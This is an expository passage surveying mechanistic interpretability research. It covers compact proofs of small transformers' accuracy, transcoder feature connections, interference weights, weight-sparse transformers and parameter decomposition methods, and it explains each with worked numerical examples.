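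The strategy in the second row uses the fact that the head averages over what it attends to. For example, if the network answers 40 on every sequence that ends in 17 and contains only 5, 17 and 40, and the same holds with 12 in place of 5, then it must also answer 40 on the sequence 5, 12, 40, 17. Roughly 200,000 checks can therefore cover all 16.8 million sequences. Each check also takes little compute, because the proof computes the quantities the checks share only once. In total, the proof needs roughly four million times fewer operations than running the network on every sequence.

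More understanding can also improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. A short proof often has to find the worst cases of two quantities separately, even though both depend on the same number. The two worst cases may require different values of that number, which makes the guarantee weaker than necessary. Gross and colleagues knew which quantities hardly varied, so they could separate out the averages and avoid most of this loss. This raised the guarantee in the third row from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with a proof of about the same length.

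The proofs also scale better than running every input. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The strategy in the second row guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes. Gross and colleagues checked 604 further networks on larger versions of the task.

Shorter proofs still gave weaker guarantees overall, even though they used more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because an explanation that simplifies more of the network usually loses more of what the network does. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better. They measured fit by how far the attention scores depended only on the size of the attended number. In the class of proofs with the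 clearest trend, fit explained 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. Tightness is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but it is comparable only between proofs of similar length.

### Small errors without structure

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices, and nearly all of the product lies along a single direction, so approximating it by that direction causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by approximating each matrix separately, but they then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The only way they knew to show that the errors did not build up was to multiply out the matrices, which a short explanation is supposed to make unnecessary.

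The problem is worse in deeper networks. If each layer can at most double an error, a proof has to allow for an error 1,024 times as large after ten layers, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, a short description of a network could be very nearly correct even if no one could prove it. They suggest that arguments about typical errors might eventually replace proofs about the worst case.

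Gauderis and colleagues argue that an explanation accurate enough to reconstruct every component will recover the behaviour of the whole network. That follows if the reconstructions are exact. If each component is allowed a small error, the errors may still build up as they pass from one component to the next.

### Proofs for MLPs and learned features

The Max-of-K networks had no MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the MLP in a small transformer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means that it returns the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had found waves (sines and cosines) going into the MLP and waves of twice the frequency coming out, but they had checked this by running all the inputs. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral:

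$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here c is a candidate answer and k sets the frequency of the wave. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Standard results on the error of such approximations give a useful bound on the MLP's output. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the MLP's number of weights and doesn't require running every pair of inputs. One formula thus replaces hundreds of neurons for every input. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

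Proofs can also help to decide between rival explanations. Two groups had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed, and turned all three explanations into proofs. For permutations of five objects, the proof based on the new explanation took a third of the time needed to run every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. The older accounts gave no useful guarantee on their own. The new explanation did not guarantee 95 per cent accuracy for the other 55 per cent of networks, even though they have only one hidden layer.

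*Evaluating Explanations*, a framework paper from 2025, recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. So far, though, people have had to write the proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how researchers could, in principle, build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. If the description is off by at most ε at one layer, the error at the next layer obeys

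$$\varepsilon^{\ell} \le K^{\ell}\,\varepsilon^{\ell-1} + \delta^{\ell}$$

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ is the new error from describing the layer's computation in terms of features.

Part of δ comes from features that interact at the same neuron. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. The neuron receives 1 and outputs 1, but calculating the output for each feature separately and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3. To keep the proof short, the researchers count only the feature with the largest contribution to each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small language model that writes children's stories, this feature made up only 30 per cent of the total contributions on average. A training penalty on the other contributions raised its share to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction.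 With a stronger penalty, keeping only one feature per neuron and token retained 63 per cent of the full reconstruction's performance in one layer, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

A preference for few active parts can therefore help describe the whole network, provided it applies to how the parts interact. But the proof is far from practical. The researchers obtained useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the full model, and they write that current crosscoders' errors are too large.

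### Objections to total length

Nobody can yet compute the total description length for a large language model. A researcher can count the bits in a dictionary and use a sample of text to estimate how many bits it takes to name the active parts. The term for unexplained behavior is much harder to estimate, because a sample can miss the rare inputs on which an explanation fails. A proof would cover those inputs, but existing proofs are for tiny networks or single layers. Even a correct total would apply only to one description, and a shorter one might exist.

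Gross and colleagues answer that difficulties with proofs are really difficulties with understanding networks. They propose compact proofs as a measure of an explanation's quality and leave open whether interpretability will scale. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have explained a whole network, but it does little to help someone who has to investigate a large model now. However, it isn't always necessary to calculate the total length of a network's description. The MNIST experiment ranked SAEs by description length at a fixed reconstruction error, and the same comparison is possible on a language model's activations.

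The ranking can also depend on how the active parts are encoded. The formula L0(B + log₂ D) counts the bits needed to identify each active part separately. In the ten-property example, where parts are either present or absent and B is zero, it gives 10 bits per input for the lookup table and 5 × log₂ 10 = 16.6 bits for the reusable parts. If each input occurs once, the reusable parts still have the shorter total description, about 18,000 bits compared with 112,640, because their dictionary is much smaller. Once each combination has occurred more than about 15 times, the lookup table has the shorter total. Encoding the reusable parts as a list of ten yes/no answers removes this reversal, because the list also takes only 10 bits per input.

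The better code is easy to find in this example because all combinations are equally common. For a dictionary of millions of features, nobody knows how often every combination occurs, so part of the difference in description length between two dictionaries may come from how well the code suits each one. A researcher who ranks explanations by length should therefore check that the ranking stays the same under other reasonable codes.

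## Reading circuits from connections that hold on every input

A short description of a whole network has to state which parts affect which others on every input. Researchers can look for these effects in the weights, but features are usually spread across many neurons, so no single weight connects one feature to another. They have to calculate the connections between features, and some of the strongest ones they find seem to have no effect on real text.

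### Splitting influence into two terms

With transcoders the calculation is short. A feature s in an early layer adds its decoder vector d_s, multiplied by its activity z_s, to the residual stream x. The input to a feature t in a later layer is the dot product of x with t's encoder vector e_t. Leaving normalisation aside,

$$x = \sum_s z_s\, d_s + \text{other terms}$$

$$e_t \cdot x = \sum_s z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t) + e_t \cdot \text{other terms}$$

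The direct contribution of s to t is therefore z_s × (d_s · e_t). Only z_s changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues, who introduced this split in 2024, call d_s · e_t input-invariant because it depends only on the transcoders' weights.

Their imagined researcher knows from patching one input that a later feature depends on a feature for Polish surnames, and wonders whether it also depends on one for English surnames. Suppose the Polish feature's decoder vector is (2, 0, 1), the English feature's is (1, 1, −2), and the later feature's encoder vector is (1, 3, 1). The fixed terms are then 3 and 2, so both surname features excite the later feature, and the researcher can see this without running the model. The Polish feature contributes 12 on a token where its activity is 4 and nothing where it is inactive, but its fixed term is 3 in both cases.

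SAE features on either side of an MLP don't allow this split. One affects the other through the MLP's neurons, and how strongly those neurons respond to a change depends on the input. A transcoder replaces the neurons, so the only nonlinear step left is the one that sets each feature's activity. Paths through attention also have a fixed term, but it is multiplied by how much one token attends to another. That amount varies with the input, and Dunefsky and colleagues don't explain it.

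Researchers can use the same calculation to find which tokens directly excite a feature, by taking the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested such scores by using them to interpret randomly chosen features without reading any text that activated those features. For one feature in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, they traced the contributing features on a few prompts whose text was hidden from them, and used the fixed terms to work out what each contributing feature meant. They found features for an opening bracket, surnames, years and semicolons, and guessed that the original feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked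 at the texts that activated it most, which confirmed the guess.

### The greater-than study

Dunefsky and colleagues also tried the method on a behaviour that others had already explained. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that one late MLP layer is important for this behaviour, and had studied its neurons.

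Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that layer with a transcoder, ran 100 prompts that differed only in the starting year, and picked out the features whose activity varied most. They then used the fixed terms to find the strongest connections into these features through an attention head that feeds the layer. These connections came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. The three features that varied most each responded to starting years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow.

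A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on the task, while many more of the layer's own neurons were needed to do as well. The transcoder never fully matched the original model, and one of its features made performance worse by promoting all years about equally. The study shows that fixed terms can match what a model does on a whole family of prompts, but the researchers still used prompts to decide which features to examine.

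### Interference between features

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the same kind of fixed term between the features of their CLTs. The global weight from s to t adds up those of s's decoder vectors that reach the residual stream before t's layer:

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Influence that attention carries between token positions is left out, because it depends on the prompt.

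A feature's global weights are the same on every input, but the largest ones don't always show what the feature does. One feature in the 18-layer research model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues attribute such weights to interference. Because the features' vectors overlap in the residual stream, nearly every pair of features has some weight between them. A positive weight between two features doesn't matter if they are never active together, however large it is.

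To see how common this is, they sampled 1,000 features and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this result suggestive, since the sample may have missed rare text where both features are active.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly reproduce the problem in networks small enough that the right answer is known. The task is to copy each feature to the output through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other. In one arrangement they observed, five features are placed in two dimensions like the corners of a pentagon. If the vectors have length 1, each feature has a weight of cos 72° = 0.31 to its two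 neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 to the other two. These 20 extra weights should all be 0. They do little harm when only one feature is present, because a small negative bias cancels the 0.31. But when both neighbours of an absent feature are present, it receives 0.62 and may wrongly appear in the output.

When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. They suggest defining interference either as the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one, or as any weight that can be removed without increasing the network's loss. Both definitions take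 too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

The note is explicitly preliminary. In it, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic write that they studied attribution graphs, which explain single prompts, mainly to avoid interference weights. It is unclear whether researchers can ignore these weights once they have found them. The weights are still part of the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think it likely that interference weights matter much less than real weights for alignment (whether a model's aims are the intended ones), but they aren't fully convinced.

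### Using data to read the weights

Ameisen and colleagues filter out interference by checking which features are active together. They multiply each global weight by a factor that they measure on a large body of text:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s and a_t are the activities of the source and target features, and E is the average over tokens. The fraction is the source's average activity, counting tokens more when the target is strongly active. A global weight of 5 between features that are never active on the same token falls to 0, while a weight of 0.5 from a source for which this average is 4 rises to 2. For the game feature, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

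The list is easier to read, but it no longer comes from the weights alone. Many extremely small weights get high scores because their features are so often active together, which means the correction does more than remove interference. A connection that matters only on rare text may also disappear if the sample contains no such text, even though rare inputs are a good reason to want a global description.

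Inhibition is also a problem for this kind of filter. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero. The filter could therefore miss features that reliably switch off Haiku's "can't answer" features.

Another way to avoid interference is to study only features active on a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, keeping features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" excite features that promote numbers ending in 5. The resulting circuit covers thousands of prompts, but the researchers again needed inputs to choose which features to study.

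### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give what they believe is the first example of a specific interference weight in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out the weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all.

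The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which it receives as several tokens. After "IN" it predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. A badly trained transcoder can't be the cause, because the weight connects an input token directly to an output token.

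Turner and colleagues scored weights by effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, and by helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. They estimated effectiveness on about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for samples and selected examples because it takes so much computation. Helpful and harmful weights came in all sizes, so a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was helpful. But the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

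A large weight can be misleading when a second path cancels its effect. For example, one feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. The same positions also affect the feature through attention, by nearly the opposite amount, so the two effects add up to a roughly constant value and don't explain when the feature is active.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss, which was about 3.3 nats at the end of training, by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million weights, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so a better filter would not shorten the description much unless it also discarded weights that help a little. Turner and colleagues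 estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but finding them would require measuring how much every weight helps.

They suspect that the main obstacle is the choice of parts. The same network may have dense connections when divided into one set of parts and sparse connections when divided into another. Filtering out interference would then be necessary for a readable global description, but not sufficient.

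### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to have few connections, instead of filtering them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

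Sparse weights limit which connections exist at all, whereas sparse activations only limit which parts of the network are active on a given input. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each have a million connections between them. If only 10 units in each layer are active on any one input, just 100 connections join active units. But another input may use a different 100, so a description of the whole network may still need all million. If instead only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, there are only 1,000 connections, even on an input that activates every unit. Gao and colleagues limited activations as well as weights, but limited activations only mildly, to about 1 in 4.

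To test whether this made circuits smaller, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks by hand. In each, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For example, it may have to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it. Each node in a circuit is very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each connection is a single nonzero weight. The researchers gave every node an on/off switch, where switching a node off fixed its activation at its average value. They trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the circuit small, aiming for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

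The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (one without the limit on its weights) that predicted its training data equally well. They were also necessary for the tasks, since ablating them severely damaged performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching closing mark.

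The researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict the model's mistakes. The model must write one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket, while an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, which suggests that they may compute depth in a similar way.

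Leo Gao's announcement of the paper (2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". They are global in that one circuit made of the model's own weights serves every prompt in a task, but a circuit doesn't explain everything its parts do. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes had exactly the same meaning across all the training data. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit's connections would be difficult to trace without prompts from the task.

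For a model of a fixed size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers don't expect such models ever to match the most capable dense models.

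They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into a four-layer dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results are preliminary, and both tests used small models and simple tasks.

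### Checking the sparse circuits

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was slight on one task. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The same pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. This was larger than the circuit of about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she", but a method that finds only computations the model performs should not have found a good circuit for the nonsense task.

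Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him". Drori pruned the model only on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can succeed on these by using the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on such sentences, so it can't have relied on the second method. But many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero.

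Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The experiments set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. The result therefore doesn't refute the quotation-mark circuit, which its discoverers also checked by hand. But it makes the 16-fold reduction harder to interpret, because a small circuit with a low task loss may not be the one the model uses.

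Individual weights can be examined without first pruning the model for a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports attempts to explain single weights in Gao and colleagues' coding model and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, and the zero weights need no explanation. The paper suggests using sparse models to develop such methods until researchers find a similarly readable way to divide the weights of dense models.

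## Splitting the weights into parts, few of which matter on any input

In a dense network, a single weight rarely means anything by itself, because many computations share it. Parameter decomposition instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and looks for a sum in which each term does one job. The goal is to explain any one input with only a few of these parts, but to draw them from a fixed set that adds up to the whole network.

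### What activations can't settle

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from early 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue against taking parts from activations. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. In their view, a method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, as an SAE does, is likely to find features of the activations, which need not be features of the model.

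One reason is that activations carry over structure from the data. For example, a network might compute something from two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in its data, yet treat them as unrelated. Its activations would still follow the curve, so an SAE would learn features for different stretches of it. Real text contains far more regularities than a network of limited size could use, and many of them will show up in its activations anyway. A commenter on the post noted, and its writers agreed, that transcoders have the same problem. If an MLP merely rotates the plane in which the curve lies, a transcoder would still learn a feature for each stretch and predict where that stretch ends up.

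Activations also don't show how the network divides up what they represent. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features does best by learning one feature per combination, because this lowers L0 from 2 to 1, as merging did in the network with ten yes/no properties. But another network could have identical activations and later layers that treat blue squares as a special case. For that network, the four combined features would be right. Adjusting the sparsity penalty can't fix this, because the two networks differ only in their later weights.

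Some directions are by-products of a computation. An MLP with ten neurons can approximate x² by adding up ten bent lines. The next weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations, the one that gives x². The network doesn't use the other nine, but the activations alone don't show this. In a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions in superposition, an SAE could find many directions that seem related to some task but that the network never reads.

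Several commenters thought the title overstated the case. They argued that researchers can intervene on a feature to check whether it affects the output, and that it is useful to know a model represents "red" and "square" even if it combines them differently from the SAE. The post's writers replied that one could defend single neurons in the same way, since neurons describe the activations without error. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to identify the features the model uses, so anyone who needs information from later computations to do that is already relying on more than one layer's activations. They concede that their examples are not conclusive, which is why the title says "may be".

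Another comment is that studying the weights alone is not enough. Researchers also have to know what the inputs stand for, because the same weights could be safe on one problem and unsafe on another. Parameter decomposition partly accounts for this, because it uses real data to determine which pieces of the weights belong together.

### Parts that add up to the network

Training stores everything a network learns in its weights, so Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms there. They treat a mechanism as a vector with one number for each weight in the network. They contend that a single direction in the space of all weights encodes a fact such as "the sky is blue", even though the neurons involved may be scattered over several layers. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

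In the latest version of the method, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for a decomposition:

- The parts sum to the network's weights.
- As few parts as possible matter on any one input.
- The parts that don't matter on an input can be removed in any combination without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

No requirement is enough alone. The whole network, taken as one part, meets every requirement except simplicity. Treating each weight as a separate part gives very simple parts that sum to the network, but millions of them may then matter on a single input.

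Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. They kept the k highest-scoring parts, ran the network with only those, and trained the parts so that the output matched the original network's. A further loss kept the sum of all parts close to the original weights, and another favoured parts that span few directions and few layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads each function over several layers.

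The method was impractical for anything larger. Each part is as big as the network, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers. The researchers also had to choose k, the number of parts an input needs, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. The method worked only in a narrow range of settings, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

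### Rank-one parts and causal importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. To save memory, they split each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{\top}$$

The vector V determines what a part reads from the incoming activations, and U determines what it writes. Suppose a part has V = (1, 0, −1) and U = (2, 1). On the activation vector (3, 5, 1), it reads 3 − 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). On (3, 5, 3), it reads 0 and writes nothing, so removing it makes no difference on that input. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a part takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations in superposition. Singular value decomposition,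 the standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, would give at most 768 pieces for this matrix.

To avoid choosing k, they trained a function that looks at the network's activations and gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that removing the part would change the output on this input, and 0 means that it can go. They tested these predictions by actually weakening the parts. Each part receives a random number r between 0 and 1, which sets its strength, or mask, m:

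$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W'(r) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}$$

A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can end up at any strength from 0 to 1. With an importance of 0.2 and r = 0.5, the strength is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Training minimises the difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks, and at the same time a penalty on importance:

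$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(f(x\mid W),\, f(x\mid W'(r))\big) + \beta \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Both terms are needed, because the function could minimize the first alone by giving every part an importance of 1, and the penalty alone by giving every part 0. As before, another loss keeps the sum of the parts close to W.

Like L1 in SAEs, this penalty approximates a count, and the exponent p determines how closely. In the 2026 version, p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A part with an importance of 0.1 then adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and about 0.40 at the end, so the penalty is easy to optimise early on and comes closer to a count later.

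The stochastic method found the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the first paper, and in two harder ones on which the attribution-based method struggled. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. The paper also describes local loss landscape decomposition, which other researchers developed at about the same time. This method finds directions in the weights by reconstructing gradients, and does not require the parts to sum to the weights.

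### Removing parts in any combination

The random masks are meant to enforce the third requirement. The attribution-based method used a simpler test, which removed all the unimportant parts at once and checked that the output stayed the same, but that test can miss parts whose effects cancel out.

Suppose on some input, part A adds 3 to the score of a candidate word and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes them together would pass even if both had an importance of 0. Removing only A lowers the score by 3. With independent random strengths for A and B, the error is 3(r_A − r_B), and its square averages 9 × 1/6 = 1.5. Training can eliminate this error only by giving both parts an importance of 1, which makes the explanation of this input two parts longer. The extra length is justified because the network does compute both effects, and someone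 who left them out would fail to predict the effect of editing A.

The same requirement rules out a lookup table with one made-up part per input. Each part gives the right output alone, so the table passes a test that removes all other parts. Random masks turn the other inputs' parts back on, at half strength on average, which pushes the output towards those inputs' answers.

Masking the weights also avoids having to choose a replacement for a removed node, such as zero or an average, because a masked part of the weights is left out of the sum. In other ablation experiments, that choice can affect the results.

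Random masks can in principle produce every combination, but they are unlikely to produce the worst ones. Suppose there are 100 parts with an importance of 0, half of which add 0.1 to a score and half of which subtract 0.1. At full strength they cancel, and with random strengths the typical error is about 0.3. But if all the negative parts are missing and all the positive ones remain, the score is wrong by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues applied the stochastic method to language models, they found combinations like this that made the masked network's predictions worse than random guessing.

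Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a second reconstruction loss. In each round of training, an optimiser takes a few steps to adjust the numbers r so that the output is as wrong as possible, and the parts and their importances must adapt. The method keeps the random masks, partly so that training doesn't neglect average cases. In superposition, even unused circuits produce some interference that an unlimited search could exploit, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't require the output to stay accurate for every combination of values. Their trained decomposition does fail against a longer search than the one used in training.

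### A penalty that looks across inputs

The stochastic version had no separate loss for simplicity, on the assumption that a rank-one part in a single matrix was simple enough. This turned out to be wrong. If two unrelated circuits write to the same direction U, their sum is

$$U V_A^{\top} + U V_B^{\top} = U\,(V_A + V_B)^{\top}$$

which is again a rank-one matrix. Provided that no input needs both circuits, the merged part is important exactly when one of the two separate parts would be. The number of important parts on each input is the same either way, so minimising it gives no reason to separate the circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in trained decompositions, where some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the number they read was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits in eight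 groups, where the circuits of each group add up to a rank-one matrix. Counting important parts favours 64 parts no more than eight.

VPD adds a penalty on how often each part is important. If n_c is the number of inputs, out of N, on which part c has an importance of 1, and it has an importance of 0 on the others, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2(1+n_c)$$

For fractional importances, n_c is the sum of |g_c|^p over the inputs. Now suppose that circuit A matters on 256 of 1,024 inputs and circuit B on another 256:

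| Decomposition | Important parts per input | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One merged part, needed on 512 inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 × log₂ 513 ≈ 4.5 |
| Two separate parts, needed on 256 inputs each | 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 × log₂ 257 ≈ 4.0 |

The argument for the logarithm is based on description length. A small rounding error in a part does damage on every input where the part matters, so a part that matters on many inputs has to be stored more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a part that matters on four times as many inputs takes one more bit for each of its numbers. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

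The method aims to need few parts on each input, but it also needed a frequency penalty, which can't be computed from a single input. Counting the parts needed on one input doesn't show whether any of them does something unrelated on another. When the penalty was too weak, the researchers got fewer parts, and each tended to perform several functions.

The requirement that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination keeps the penalty from bringing back the lookup table, even though 512 parts that each matter on one input would have a total penalty of only 0.5. A single mechanism doesn't divide into pieces that matter on different inputs. Two half-strength copies of it would both be important on all 512 inputs, doubling the penalty to about 9.0. In practice, too, the number of parts in use hardly changed when the researchers allowed for more.

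### A small language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are in the 24 weight matrices they decomposed, and the rest convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 parts had an importance above zero at each token position, about 2 per cent of those in use. The second layer used 848 parts, with 19 important per token, while the last used 3,472, with 92 important per token.

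Each part contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, roughly as many as the weights they represent. By this measure, the description of the whole network is no shorter than the network itself. The description of a single token is shorter, because the 205 important parts contain between 1 and 3 per cent as many numbers as the weights.

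To see how much of the model's ability the parts capture, the researchers measured cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. They also looked up when the original model had reached the same cross-entropy during its own training, which gives the share of training compute recovered:

| Parts kept | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered |
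|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When only the important parts remain, the model gives the right token about a fifth less probability, on a geometric average, than the original model does. The original had reached this level after roughly 12,000 of its 100,000 training steps. So the 205 parts reproduce a competent but clearly weaker model, in which whatever the original learned in the last 88 per cent of its training is missing or incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that, when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4,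 reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. They caution that the two figures are comparable only if both models used their training with similar efficiency.

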